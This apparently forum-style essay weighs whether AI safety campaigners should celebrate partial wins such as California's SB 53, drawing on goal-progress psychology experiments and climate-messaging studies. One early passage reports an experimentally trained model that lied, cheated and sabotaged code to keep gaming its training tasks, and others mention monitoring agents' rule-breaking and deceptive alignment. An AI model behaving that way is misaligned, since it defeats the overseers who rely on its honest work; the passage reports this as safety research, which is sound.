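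The biggest uncertainty is whether progress on alignment can be measured in person-years. If alignment needs a conceptual breakthrough, most of the work so far may have been wasted and the true figure could be close to zero. The researcher doubted this but couldn't rule it out. The estimate also assumes that the first superintelligence will resemble today's language models or at least be able to consult one.

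Even on these fairly hopeful assumptions, the work may not be finished in time. The field has been growing by about 20% a year. At that rate, the total work done would multiply by about 2.5 in five years. If 10% of the needed work is done now, that would rise to 25%, and if 20% is done, to 50%. If growth rose to 50% a year, the total would multiply by about four, bringing the share done to 40% or 80%. A commenter objected that researchers now get more done in a year than engineers did in the 1800s. The researcher replied that the 10% estimate already allowed for this because it was based mostly on progress in the past five years.

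Some of what the researcher counted as progress would alarm most people. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had deliberately trained a model badly to see what would happen, and that the model would lie, cheat and sabotage code so that it could keep gaming its training tasks. Researchers can use such a model to test whether their methods would catch a dangerous one. Chan, by contrast, was encouraged because nobody had caught models sabotaging the labs' work. They can both be right, because Anthropic made its model as an experiment.

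### What would be enough?

People can agree on every fact about a law and still disagree about whether it is a win. Suppose one supporter of the RAISE Act thinks an AI catastrophe would come from a careless company. She would expect the law to remove a good part of the danger by making companies publish their plans and report their accidents. Her friend thinks nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so even the most careful company would lose control of one. He sees little value in the law unless it leads to a stronger one.

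The argument over Anthropic's November measures is of this kind. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and he thinks the right choices could make them very small. If so, a company that raises the industry's standards is making everyone safer. Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", and that the company pushes others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself. He could welcome the 14-day wait and still think Anthropic is making the situation worse overall.

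The same disagreement affects how people judge legislation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank report on the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A safety group complained that the federal draft in June did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". People who disagree like this would do better to say in advance what they think would be enough and then ask how much closer the law brings them, because studying its text further won't settle whether it is worth celebrating.

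Growth in the risk can also outpace a real win. Suppose a company's monitoring system catches 90% of its agents' attempts to break the rules, and after a year of good work it catches 97%. If the agents made 1,000 attempts in the first year, 100 got through. If the company runs far more agents in the second year and they make 10,000 attempts, 300 get through. The engineers who improved the system can rightly be proud of it, but the company is less safe than it was.

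Laws can fall behind in the same way. New York will get a summary of internal risks every three months, which would have seemed like excellent access a few years ago. But between early September and mid-November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, canceled its successor and released the model after that. At that pace, a model described in a summary could be out of date before an official reads about it.

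## What are the arguments for and against celebrating interim wins?

People who agree that a law is a win still have to decide what to do about it. "Celebrating" can mean any of these:

- thanking colleagues in private, for example with a dinner for the team that worked on a bill
- reporting progress to supporters and funders
- announcing a success to the public or to lawmakers.

People often defend one kind of celebration and hear objections to another. For example, someone might defend a dinner because it helps morale, and be told that a press release will make voters complacent. That fear is no reason to cancel the dinner, but the dinner's effect on morale doesn't justify issuing a press release either.

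### Winning as a source of influence

Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued in *AI coordination needs clear wins* (2022) that wins build influence, a case that has little to do with morale. The community had put a lot of effort into getting the big AI companies to cooperate but had few clear results. He thought many people were saving their influence for when it mattered most. In his view, influence grows with use, because people who see someone get things done take that person more seriously next time. Failure has the opposite effect, so he recommended starting with small, clear wins and working up to larger ones.

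His evidence was that American presidents who succeed in Congress tend to keep succeeding there. But a president with a large majority would win both early and late votes even if the early wins didn't cause the later ones. AI companies also face more commercial pressure to ignore a successful campaigner than members of Congress do to ignore a popular president of their own party.

Whether small wins should come first depends partly on timelines. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of getting a strong law if it tries now. It could instead try for a weak law first, with an 80% chance of success. If winning raises its later chance of a strong law to 30% and losing cuts it to 10%, starting small gives it a 26% chance overall (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%). But starting small takes time, and if there is more than about a 23% chance that the strong law would then come too late, the group has better odds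 trying for it now. A commenter on Hubinger's post thought that people who win can't move straight on to something bigger, because they need time to persuade the powerful people who have only just begun to listen.

A week later Hubinger proposed, as a first small win, that the companies commit to monitoring their models for deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. He didn't ask for the commitment to be highly public or legally binding. That made it easier to get, but a commitment that few people hear about can't impress many, and a company can quietly drop it later.

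### Giving people the good news

Those who benefit from this kind of work often can't speak about it themselves. The *Celebrating wins discussion thread* gives this as a reason for the community to tell stories of its wins, since beneficiaries are "frequently voiceless (literally)". Hens freed from cages, for example, can't describe how they benefited. If a safety law prevents a catastrophe, the people it saves will probably never know they were in danger.

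The same silence means that no beneficiary will correct an exaggerated claim. The thread invites people to celebrate their own and their friends' work, which they are most likely to overrate. When one reader posted that Malaysia's Islamic authority had declared that cultivated meat can be halal, another agreed that this was great but wondered whether effective altruists had helped bring it about. AI safety groups could ask the same about SB 53. If a group celebrates everything it welcomes, its supporters can't tell whether their money helped.

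Hiding good news also misleads people. If a group backs ten bills and three pass, supporters who hear only about the seven defeats may decide that lobbying is hopeless, and a funder may close a program that works. Supporters who hear only about the three victories will think lobbying is easy. *EA's success no one cares about* complains that critics of effective altruism don't mention its wins. A commenter replied that wins got plenty of attention, for example in conference programs, and that saying nobody cares could feed the negativity the post was trying to fight. The alignment researchers who underestimated their colleagues' optimism in AE Studio's survey made a similar mistake.

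This is a strong argument for accurate reporting, but accurate reporting doesn't require much celebration. A table of results would inform a funder just as well. Honesty also requires the group to publish its defeats, which celebration threads rarely mention.

Some people in the field think that talking mostly about failure also leads to bad plans. It is easy to justify work on cybersecurity by describing how someone could steal a model, but harder to describe how everything could turn out well, because such stories are controversial and easy to criticize. These people argue that humanity has to avoid every path to failure but needs only one path to success, so researchers should at least consider what success would look like. Success might be a method for making AI systems that reliably pass on their good behavior to more powerful successors, or a permanent halt to AI progress.

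The contrast between failure and success is less sharp than it sounds, because a path to success must also avoid every failure. If there are ten independent dangers and a 90% chance of avoiding each, the chance of avoiding them all is 35%. A plan for success is most useful when it deals with several dangers at once. A halt that removed five of the ten would raise the chance to 59%.

Describing what success would look like helps a person judge interim wins, though she can do so without celebrating anything. For example, if she wants a permanent halt, she can ask whether the incident reports that SB 53 requires would help a government enforce one.

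### Companies that want the credit

The term "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", the environmentalists' word for companies making themselves look greener than they are. Companies can use even real improvements this way. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment a little, but hotels might care less about saving water if it were cheaper.

Safety-washing is hard to detect because AI safety is poorly defined and inconsistently measured, as *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) points out. A model may do better on a safety test only because it is more capable in general, and its developer can then present an ordinary upgrade as progress on safety.

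A commenter on *Beware safety washing* thought people should be slower to accuse companies. Outsiders can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to say objectively that a company is doing it wrong. That is fair, but that uncertainty should also make people slower to congratulate companies. The safest thing to praise is a specific sacrifice, such as a canceled launch.

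People can also fool themselves about whether their work contributes to AI safety. One person quit a well-paid job to become a policy trainee working on AI in the European Parliament, then realized that they had been looking for something that merely resembled a contribution. They had only a tenuous idea of how the work would make AI safer, and most of the people they met in AI policy seemed to be making similar mistakes. The trainee compared such work to banning plastic straws to stop climate change. A reader replied that indirect effects are often very large, and that policy could matter far more to AI safety than straws do to the climate. Both could be right, since policy as a whole may matter enormously even if a particular traineeship achieves nothing. Celebrating every policy job as a win would make it harder to notice which ones achieve nothing.

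PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, tries to prepare its members for the possibility that the industry may try to persuade them it is already doing what they want. An organizer says in the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that the group's culture should teach people to expect this. A volunteer in Australia had suggested guidelines for ethical investors that would account for how much a company adds to catastrophic risk. Within minutes, a representative of another national chapter who had worked on climate campaigns warned that companies could set up a sham consortium to regulate themselves, and gave examples from greenwashing.

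### If only a large change would be enough

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a global ban on superintelligence, doesn't support policies that it thinks fail to deal with the risk of extinction, such as a moratorium on data centers. On this view, there is little reason to celebrate a minor law, because it leaves that risk in place.

But ControlAI does publicize partial successes. In its annual report, ControlAI (2026) counts more than 110 British lawmakers who support its campaign and two debates in the House of Lords. ControlAI values the lawmakers' signatures because it hopes they will lead to national bans and then an international agreement, not because they make AI safer by themselves. So even people who think only a ban would be enough can celebrate an interim win, as long as they can explain how it brings a ban closer.

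A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum takes a middle position, arguing that weak regulations can't do much about AI with the wrong goals but are still worth supporting because they may make stronger ones possible. The writer thinks any extra effort should go to strong regulation because time is short. A statement in support of SB 53 took an organization almost no effort and didn't crowd out a stronger bill, because none was competing with it. Two years of staff time is different, because that time could go to strong regulation. The objection that small gains are beside the point is therefore most useful to someone deciding what to work on or fund next, and is a poor reason to be cold to colleagues who have just finished their work.

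Others doubt that small wins can add up quickly enough and want to prepare instead for a sudden change, such as an AI disaster that makes governments willing to act. A group that follows this strategy could go for years without a public success. It would have to celebrate other things, such as finishing a draft of an emergency law, or keep its staff motivated without any wins.

### Does praise use up the pressure?

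Lawmakers who have just passed a weak AI law may see no need for another. If this "regulation fatigue" prevented a strong law, the weak one would have done harm. But a weak law could also make a strong one more likely by getting lawmakers used to regulating AI. The evidence doesn't clearly favor either possibility.

Regulation fatigue is mainly an argument against passing weak laws, though. Once the governor has signed one, campaigners don't restore any pressure on him by staying silent about it. But they can control how much credit they give him. He gains little by signing a second bill if they already call him the man who made AI safe, but if they give him no credit, other governors may conclude that these campaigners are impossible to please.

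Praise can also put pressure on decision-makers. While SB 53 awaited Governor Gavin Newsom's signature, a California State Senate press release quoted an executive at the advocacy group Common Sense Media calling the bill "a triumph for transparency and trust". Other supporters in the release urged Newsom to sign. Celebrating early probably made a veto a little more awkward for him.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics had objected to its liability for harm caused by AI, its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, and its rule that cloud computing companies check who their customers are. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supported SB 1047 but complained that amendments had left it useful only after something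 terrible had happened. He also wrote in the headline that the bill wouldn't be "nearly enough", so Marcus could ask for more the next day without contradicting himself.

Holding out for a better law risks ending up with a worse one or none. LawAI, a legal think tank, argues that this is the likely result if imperfect bills like the RAISE Act fail. It was answering critics who found such bills badly designed, but the argument also applies to people who find them too weak. California fits the prediction. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the bill that followed was "much narrower than its predecessor", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). But this is a single case, and SB 1047 failed because of the veto, not because safety campaigners had refused to support it.

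### Wins that didn't last

In 2023 a contributor to *Let's celebrate some wins*, an earlier thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether President Biden's executive order on AI counted as a win. The answer given was that it was too early to say, but about 60% yes. Around the same time, another writer on the forum saw the order as a clear sign that society would give AI something close to the attention it deserved. The writer urged the community to reconsider which parts of the problem would be solved without its help, but wasn't telling anyone to relax.

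Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the "60% yes" has held up much better than a confident announcement would have. Anyone who had moved to other work because regulation seemed to be on its way would have moved too soon. Complacency can take this form in conscientious people, who keep working but drop a problem that hasn't been solved.

Public thanks can also look bad in hindsight. In the *Celebrations and gratitude thread*, someone thanked Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the team that gave away money from it. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023. The person had good reason to be grateful for the grants, but thanking a donor on a public forum also vouches for him, which a private email would not have done.

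### Groups that judge their own work

Organizations that depend on donations have a reason to call whatever they produce a win. ControlAI says that its first year or so has "proven" that going directly to lawmakers works, and it invites potential donors to get in touch. It reports that about 30,000 people sent 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. This shows that the campaign reached people, and the signatures show that lawmakers will put their names to a statement, but neither shows that lawmakers will vote for a ban when they have something to lose by it. ControlAI acknowledges that the next task in Britain is to turn this momentum into policy.

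PauseAI's British branch had even more reason to look successful, because it cost about £100,000 a year and its confirmed funding ran out at the end of June 2026. *One year of PauseAI UK* lists two conferences, an open letter signed by 63 politicians and an event in the European Parliament. The achievements are still real, but a group that may be unable to pay its organizer next month is unlikely to open its report with a failed campaign.

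Outside evaluators can help. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* found that about three policy advisors, starting with no contacts, had gathered 125 signatories in 16 months, making it one of the fastest campaigns the evaluators had found in recent British politics. An outside judgment is worth more than the group's own, but this one measures how well ControlAI persuades politicians rather than how much safer the world is.

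Groups can also define success in advance. If a director writes down in January what would count as success, it is harder for her to call any outcome a success in December. Some researchers attach a questionnaire to their papers in which they must explain how the work reduces existential risk. Skeptics expect people to fill it in mechanically, as they do other forms. Its defenders reply that a written claim at least gives critics something specific to dispute.

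The Australian branch of PauseAI avoids much of the problem by reporting what it did. Under the heading "Progress", it says that in March 2026 it contacted three politicians and thanked three public figures for taking AI risk seriously, without claiming that anyone changed their mind. One of its directors does believe his meetings are shifting politicians' views, but "way too gradually!"

### Which objections apply to which kind of celebration

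| Objection | Thanking colleagues privately | Reporting to supporters and funders | Announcing to the public or lawmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps companies with safety-washing | Hardly, unless a company publicizes the party | Somewhat, if the report repeats a company's claims | Strongly, if it praises a company |
| Small gains are beside the point | Weakly, because people can deserve thanks for a small gain | Strongly, because funders are choosing what to pay for next | Somewhat, if people hear that the problem is solved |
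| Praise uses up pressure | No | Somewhat, if supporters stop giving or calling | Strongly, if lawmakers get full credit for a partial fix |
| Groups overrate their own work | Somewhat, because a team can fool itself | Strongly, because money depends on it | Strongly, because few readers will check |

None of the objections is a good reason to stop thanking colleagues. The most serious risk of doing so is that a team starts to believe its own praise, and someone can correct that at the next planning meeting. Most of the dispute is about the other two columns, where a lot depends on the wording.

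### Two announcements of the same law

When Newsom signed SB 53, Michael Kleinman, head of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, called the signing a "landmark moment" and added that more work remained (Kleinman, 2025, *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*). But he exaggerated when he said the law's protections were the same safeguards that every other industry has, including pharmaceuticals. A drug company needs a regulator's approval before selling a new drug, while SB 53 lets developers release a model without anyone's approval.

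An invented campaign group could go much further in the same direction:

> Victory in California! Governor Newsom has signed SB 53, the first American law on catastrophic risks from AI. Thanks to you, the world's most powerful AI companies finally have to put safety first, and we can all sleep a little easier tonight.

Or it could write this:

> Governor Newsom has signed SB 53. Large AI developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and whistleblowers at these companies will have legal protection. The law doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models or stop anyone from building a system that nobody can control. We don't know how much risk it removes. It takes effect in January, and we will read the companies' frameworks and publish what we find by the end of February. Congress may try again to override state AI laws,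 so we're asking you to urge your representative to oppose that. Thank you to the more than 400 of you who wrote to the governor.

The first version is wrong that companies have to put safety first. The law only requires them to publish a plan, which could be a poor one. "You did it!" also suggests that the job is finished, and it credits readers with a result that nobody can trace to them. The second version thanks readers for something they certainly did, and gives them a next step and a date by which they can check whether the group kept its word.

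The second version is more than twice as long, and many people will read only the first line. The group could put the next step there: "California has an AI safety law. Now we have to check that companies follow it." The senator who wrote the bill may also not enjoy hearing about its gaps on the day it becomes law, so the group could send him a separate letter that thanks him for the incident reports and asks for a meeting about what comes next.

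Funders need more than either version provides. They should hear what the campaign cost, which of the group's other bills failed, and whether SB 53 would probably have passed without the group. The staff already know most of this, so at dinner the director can simply thank them.

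## What do experiments show about progress and effort?

People can draw different conclusions from the same win. After a dinner celebrating SB 53, one person might take her two years of work on the bill as a sign that she cares about the cause and start on the next bill on Monday, while another might feel that a big part of the work is done and sign up for a pottery class she has been putting off.

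The first person reads her two years of work as a sign of commitment to the goal, so she keeps going. The second reads the same progress as a sign that the goal is nearer, which lets her ease off and spend time on other things. *Looking Back or Looking Ahead* (Ross, 2025), a doctoral thesis on how people think about their own progress, traces the commitment reading partly to the theory that people learn what they value by watching what they do. The progress reading comes from control theory, in which people compare where they are with where they want to be and work harder when the gap is wide.

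Supporters of celebration in effect assume that people will see an interim win as a sign of commitment, while opponents assume they will see it as a sign of progress. Experiments suggest that a small change in wording can change which way people see it, though most of those experiments were about things like dieting, exams and free coffee.

### Dieters, students and gym-goers

Fishbach and Dhar (2005), in *Goals as Excuses or Guides*, gave 45 female students who wanted to lose weight a drawing of an arrow and asked them to color in the distance to their ideal weight. The arrow's scale ended at 5 pounds for some and at 25 for others. A woman 4 pounds from her ideal would color 80% of the short scale but only 16% of the long one, so the long scale made her seem close to her goal. Each woman then chose a chocolate bar or an apple as a parting gift. In the long-scale group 85% chose the chocolate,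 compared with 58% in the short-scale group.

This result rests on few people. The percentages and the test statistic fit groups of 26 and 19, so 22 of 26 women in the long-scale group took the chocolate, compared with 11 of 19 in the other group. If one woman in the long-scale group had switched to the apple, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Fishbach and Dhar acknowledged that the long scale might have made the women less committed to losing weight, rather than making them feel further along.

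In their second study, 40 students wrote down how long they had spent on coursework the previous day, on a form where another student seemed to have written and crossed out either "30 minutes" or "5 hours". Students who saw "30 minutes" felt that they were making more progress, rating it 5.2 out of 7 compared with 4.2, and were keener to go out with friends, watch television and have fun. But they hadn't studied significantly longer than the others. They were reacting to how far along they felt, so people might also ease off when a danger hasn't really shrunk. An AI safety team, for example, could feel well ahead just by comparing itself with a company that does almost nothing on safety.

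The third study is the most useful for planning a celebration. Fishbach and Dhar asked 50 students to imagine studying hard all day, and gave them similar examples about saving money and staying healthy. Half the students rated how committed they would feel to the goal, and the other half rated how much progress they would feel they had made. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to do something that conflicted with the goal, such as going out with friends that night. The average rating was 4.73 out of 7 among students asked about progress and 3.97 among those asked about commitment.

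Both groups imagined the same day's work, so changing one question shifted the answer by about three-quarters of a point. The 95% interval for that shift is wide, from roughly 0.15 to 1.4 points, and the students were only predicting what they would do. If the result carries over to real teams, a director should consider how she words a toast, because "You stuck with this for two years because you care about it" encourages people to see their work as a sign of commitment, while "We're a third of the way there" encourages them to see it as progress.

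People may even relax because of progress they haven't made yet. In the fourth study, 52 students at a university gym rated how much they wanted a tasty but fatty dinner. Those on their way in wanted it more than those on their way out, by 3.58 to 2.88 on a five-point scale. Those arriving also expected to gain more from their workout than those leaving thought they had gained. Fishbach and Dhar suggest that people overestimate future progress and reward themselves for it in advance, but people may also just want different food after exercising. If Fishbach and Dhar are right, supporters of AI safety might relax as soon as a company signs a pledge. Anyone who relaxed when companies signed the White House accord in September was counting on work the companies hadn't done yet.

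In these experiments, easing off usually meant giving in to a temptation or having fun instead of working, which may be what an exhausted researcher needs. Many respondents to Clearer Thinking's survey couldn't easily switch off from work, and a win that lets such people spend Saturday with friends might keep them in the field longer. A celebration does harm when people drop work that still needs doing, for instance if nobody reads the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires companies to publish.

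Fishbach and Dhar also suggested that splitting a big, abstract goal into concrete steps might help people who are thinking about their commitment but hold back people who are thinking about their progress. They reasoned that the steps make the goal easier to pursue but also make progress easier to see, which gives people more occasions to ease off. They left this idea, which bears directly on interim wins, for later research.

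A related idea, moral licensing, is that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. For example, an executive who has just canceled a risky launch might feel entitled to approve the next one. The idea concerns a person's sense of being good, so it could apply even when the good deed didn't advance a particular goal. The evidence for moral licensing has weakened, so it can't be cited as proof that celebration makes people complacent. Kuper and Bott reanalyzed the published experiments in 2019 and concluded that publication bias had inflated the effect. Journals are more likely to publish an experiment that finds an effect than one that doesn't.

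### What a group has done and what remains

A charity can truthfully describe its progress by what it has raised or by what it still needs. UT Austin's *Study Explores Best Motivating Factors for Pursuing a Shared Goal* (2011) describes an experiment with the South Korean office of Compassion International, a Christian child-sponsorship charity, shortly after riots in Kenya. The campaign was 52% of the way to its goal of 10 million won. The researchers sent letters to 973 randomly selected people, telling some that the charity had raised 5,200,000 won (to-date framing) and others that it needed another 4,800,000 won (to-go framing).

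Minjung Koo and Ayelet Fishbach proposed in 2008 that whether a charity should emphasize the money it has raised or the money it still needs depends on how committed the reader is. Someone who is unsure about a cause wants to know whether it is worth joining, and money already raised suggests that other people think so. A regular donor already believes in the cause and wants to know whether the charity still needs her help, which a shortfall suggests it does. In their charity field study, regular donors responded better to letters about what was still needed, while people who hadn't given before responded better to letters about what the charity had already raised.

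Ross describes another of their experiments, in which students imagined being about halfway through studying for two exams. One exam was in a core course and the other in an elective they were less committed to. Each student then saw a chart for one of the exams, showing either the work done or the work remaining. Students planned to put more effort into the core exam if they saw what remained, and more into the elective if they saw what they had done.

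According to Ross, other researchers have reported the same pattern among people cutting down on internet use and among members of a loyalty program trying to keep their status. *Motivation resulting from completed and missing actions*, a chapter by researchers at the University of Chicago and Sungkyunkwan University, extends the idea by proposing that beginners are motivated by what they have accomplished and experienced people by what they have yet to do. This agreement is encouraging, but a literature review can only cite studies its author knows about, and studies that found no effect are harder to find.

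In the expectancy-value theories that Ross reviews, a person's commitment to a goal depends on how much she values it multiplied by how likely she thinks she is to reach it. A researcher might have spent ten years on alignment and think that nothing matters more, but have concluded that her work can't help. By this measure, her commitment is close to zero because she sees almost no chance of success. If the measure is right, she should respond like the person who has never donated. Telling her how much remains could be the worst thing to do, and her colleagues may well do it because she looks so dedicated.

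She may also be unlikely to look back without prompting. In *Which Factors Are Associated with Monitoring Goal Progress?*, people who had worked on a goal for a long time were less likely to judge their progress by comparing it with the past. A colleague who remembers what the field was like when she joined could make that comparison for her.

Understanding these effects doesn't seem to help people get more done. Across seven studies with 2,792 participants, Ross found that people had roughly the right idea, on average, about which framing suits which level of commitment. But in the two studies where this was tested, people with more accurate beliefs made no more progress on their goals, though in one of them they reported less distress and difficulty along the way.

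### Early and late in a campaign

The stage of the work may also matter. According to PsyPost's *Sticking to our goals*, Koo and Fishbach later predicted that people would be more motivated when they focused on whichever was smaller, the work they had done or the work that remained.

The reason is partly arithmetic. When 15% of a job is done, one more percentage point adds about 6.7% to the work done (1/15) but takes only about 1.2% off the work left (1/85), so the same step looks nearly six times as big when measured against the work done. When 85% is done, the reverse is true, and at the halfway point the step is 2% by either measure. This could explain why motivation tends to sag in the middle of a long task, when both the start and the finish are far away.

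That reasoning is based on people pursuing their own goals, such as a free coffee, and group efforts may work differently. Kim and Reeck (2019), in *Getting Everyone Onboard*, asked Americans online to imagine a café's drive to save 10,000 disposable cups from landfill. Some participants saw that customers had saved 8,500 cups, and others saw that 1,500 remained. Kim and Reeck expected Democrats to support the drive either way and Republicans to be less keen.

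The framing made little difference to the 184 Democrats in the analysis. The 80 Republicans found the goal about as desirable as the Democrats did when they saw the 8,500 cups, but less desirable when they saw the 1,500. Seeing the 8,500 also led them to rate the impact of their own participation higher, at 5.1 out of 7 compared with 4.4. This result favors celebrating interim wins, because news of what other people had achieved made less committed people think their own contribution would count, which is close to what supporters of celebrating predict.

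Early in the drive, however, Kim and Reeck found that Republicans were more motivated to take part when they saw how much remained than when they saw the total so far. Kim and Reeck had predicted this because a small total suggests that few other people care.

Political party is a crude measure of commitment. Even the Republicans rated the café's goal 6.1 out of 7 on average, so they hardly opposed it. The café was also imaginary, so participants didn't actually have to carry a mug.

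### A field that is 15% done

The researcher who compared alignment with steam engines and Apollo guessed that 10% to 20% of the work was done. Using the middle of that range, a speaker could tell an audience either that the field has done 15% of the work or that 85% remains. The audience might include a committed alignment researcher who thinks her work helps and a physics student wondering whether to join the field.

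Koo and Fishbach's 2008 result predicts that the researcher and the student need different sentences. The researcher already believes in the work and is mainly asking herself whether she is doing enough. Hearing that 85% remains suggests she should do more, while hearing that 15% is done may let her relax a little. The student is asking whether alignment is a real field in which effort leads to progress. Hearing that 15% is done gives him some reason to think it is, but hearing that 85% remains may make the work seem hopeless.

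The other two results disagree with parts of that prediction.

| Result | Better framing for the committed researcher | Better framing for the undecided student |
|---|---|---|
| Koo and Fishbach on commitment | 85% remains | 15% is done |
| Koo and Fishbach on the smaller part | 15% is done | 15% is done |
| Kim and Reeck on the early stage of a group drive | Little difference | 85% remains |

The first row probably deserves the most weight for the researcher, because it is the only one based partly on real donations. But the exam study described work that was about half finished, so it can isolate the effect of commitment but doesn't show what happens at 15%. Which row matters most for the student depends on whether he is more like someone who has never given to a charity or a Republican looking at a café's drive to save disposable cups, and he might be like neither.

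If the first row is right, a group with a mixed audience gains little by choosing one framing for everybody. In an invented example, a newsletter asks 300 committed readers and 700 undecided ones to volunteer. With to-go framing, 12% of the committed readers and 1% of the undecided ones agree, or 43 people in total. With to-date framing, the rates are 8% and 3%, or 45 people. Sending each group the framing that suits it would bring in 57. An average over everyone can therefore hide two real and opposite effects.

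Applying these findings to AI safety means extrapolating a long way from small, short experiments. Students who imagine an exam know when it will take place and roughly what will be on it, and a customer with a coffee card can count the stamps, but nobody knows whether alignment is 15% done. A committed person might also respond well to hearing once that 85% remains, and badly to hearing it every month for five years.

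To-go framing is especially unreliable without an agreed endpoint. A group can list what it has achieved without knowing how much work the whole problem will take, but it can't say how much remains. The total can also change. Suppose the field has completed 15 units of work out of 100. A year later it has completed 20, but more capable models have raised the total to 160. The amount done has grown by a third, while the share done has fallen from 15% to 12.5%. A supporter who heard only one of these figures would think the field had a good year or was losing ground, depending on which one it was.

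How close people think they are to a goal could also change how they react to good news. *Dynamics of multiple-goal pursuit*, which draws on a diary study and two experiments, reports that emotions about progress can have opposite effects on effort depending on how near the goal is. So a researcher who thinks alignment is 15% done and a colleague who thinks it is nearly solved could respond to the same celebration in opposite ways, with the colleague presumably more likely to reduce their effort.

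### Progress over months of real work

The organizational psychologist Karl Weick argued on theoretical grounds in "Small Wins" (1984) that people who think about a social problem at its full scale can feel so overwhelmed that they think less clearly, and that they do better if they recast it as a series of limited, concrete results. He also thought that a run of such results could attract allies and discourage opponents, much as Hubinger later argued that wins build influence.

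Weick's argument is theoretical, and it suits some problems better than others. A city can clean up litter one street at a time, and each clean street is a gain even if the campaign stops there. Alignment may not divide up like that. If its core is a single unsolved question, a group could finish ten smaller projects and be no closer to an answer. But those projects might still help by keeping people in the field long enough to work on the central question.

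Teresa Amabile and Steven Kramer had members of project teams at work keep daily diaries. People tended to feel better and more motivated on days when they made progress on work they found meaningful. This is much closer to working in an AI safety organization than choosing between chocolate and an apple is, because the participants were working with colleagues on projects they cared about.

Diaries can't easily show cause and effect. Someone who wakes up in a good mood may get more done, and a day without meetings could improve both her mood and her output. If she records both in the same evening entry, her mood may also affect how she describes the work. Researchers could check whether progress on Tuesday predicts effort on Wednesday, which would help establish the order of events, but a quiet week could still have improved both.

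The diary finding also concerns making progress rather than celebrating it. Instead of holding a party, a manager who applied it might cancel meetings or fix an unreliable computer cluster so that her staff could finish an experiment.

An alignment researcher may have trouble telling whether she has made progress. In *Which Factors Are Associated with Monitoring Goal Progress?*, people who thought about their progress in quantifiable terms monitored it more and found monitoring easier. She can count the models she has tested or the pages she has drafted, though nobody can measure each day how much safer the world is. If she counts these for too long without asking whether they help, she could end up like the trainee in the European Parliament who realized that the work only looked like a contribution.

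### Imagining success

In experiments published in 2011, Heather Kappes and Gabriele Oettingen found that people who fantasized about an ideal future had less energy afterwards. They suggested that such fantasies let people enjoy success in their minds, so they don't summon the energy to achieve it.

Imagining a success is different from noting a real one, so this isn't necessarily an argument against celebrating. A campaigner who daydreams about a treaty banning superintelligence enjoys imagining it but doesn't learn how to obtain it. If she works on a bill and the governor signs it, she can find out which arguments persuaded which legislators and use them again. The signing also gives her some evidence that her efforts can succeed, if the bill wouldn't have passed without her.

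The finding also doesn't count against planning for success, because planning forces people to consider obstacles that a pleasant fantasy leaves out. For example, someone who tries to work out how inspectors could verify a ban on training powerful models runs into problems such as hidden data centers and countries that refuse to sign.

At a party for SB 53, staff could remember how they persuaded a doubtful legislator, or they could imagine the international treaty they feel sure the law will lead to. Imagining the treaty is closer to what people did in Kappes and Oettingen's experiments.

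## What happened when other movements won partial victories or spread alarm?

Climate change resembles AI risk more than a diet or an exam does. Nobody can fix it alone, the worst harm lies in the future, and each success leaves most of the problem in place. Climate campaigners also argue about hope. Some think gloomy messages wear people out, while others fear good news lets them relax. Psychologists have tested both kinds of message on tens of thousands of people.

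### Good news about emissions

In 2014 global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether news like this would motivate people. They gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about the world's progress in cutting emissions. Compared with people who read the pessimistic message, those who read the optimistic one saw climate change as less of a risk to them, felt less distress and were less motivated to act on it. The optimistic message also did not raise their sense of efficacy.

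Opponents of celebration would have predicted this result, because felt need fell and efficacy didn't rise to compensate. But the clearest difference was between good news and bad news. A group whose bill has just passed usually chooses between announcing it and keeping quiet, so comparing good news with the neutral message would be more useful. The experiment was also fairly small. If the three groups were equal in size, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, and it could easily have missed a smaller rise in efficacy.

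The good news was also about global emissions, and readers had no particular reason to think that they or people like them were responsible for it. A message about a successful campaign might have a different effect.

### What people are hopeful about

*Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger et al., 2023) combined 46 studies of how hope relates to engagement with climate change, including changing one's habits, supporting climate policies and lobbying officials. Overall, hopeful people were slightly more engaged, with a correlation of 0.18, but the correlation depended heavily on what they were hopeful about.

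| Object of hope | Correlation with engagement | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Taking action, alone or with others | 0.40 | 7 |
| A climate message they had just seen | 0.26 | 9 |
| A goal or solution | 0.25 | 13 |
| Life in general | 0.20 | 3 |
| Climate change in general | 0.13 | 9 |
| The problem being minor or going away without big changes | −0.40 | 5 |

The first row is close to efficacy and the last is close to complacency. Two people could both say in a survey that they feel hopeful about AI, one because she thinks her lobbying works and the other because he thinks the danger is hype. Averaging their answers would not show this difference.

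These correlations don't show that hope makes people act. All the purely correlational studies measured hope and engagement at the same time, and someone who already goes to climate meetings will probably feel hopeful about going to them.

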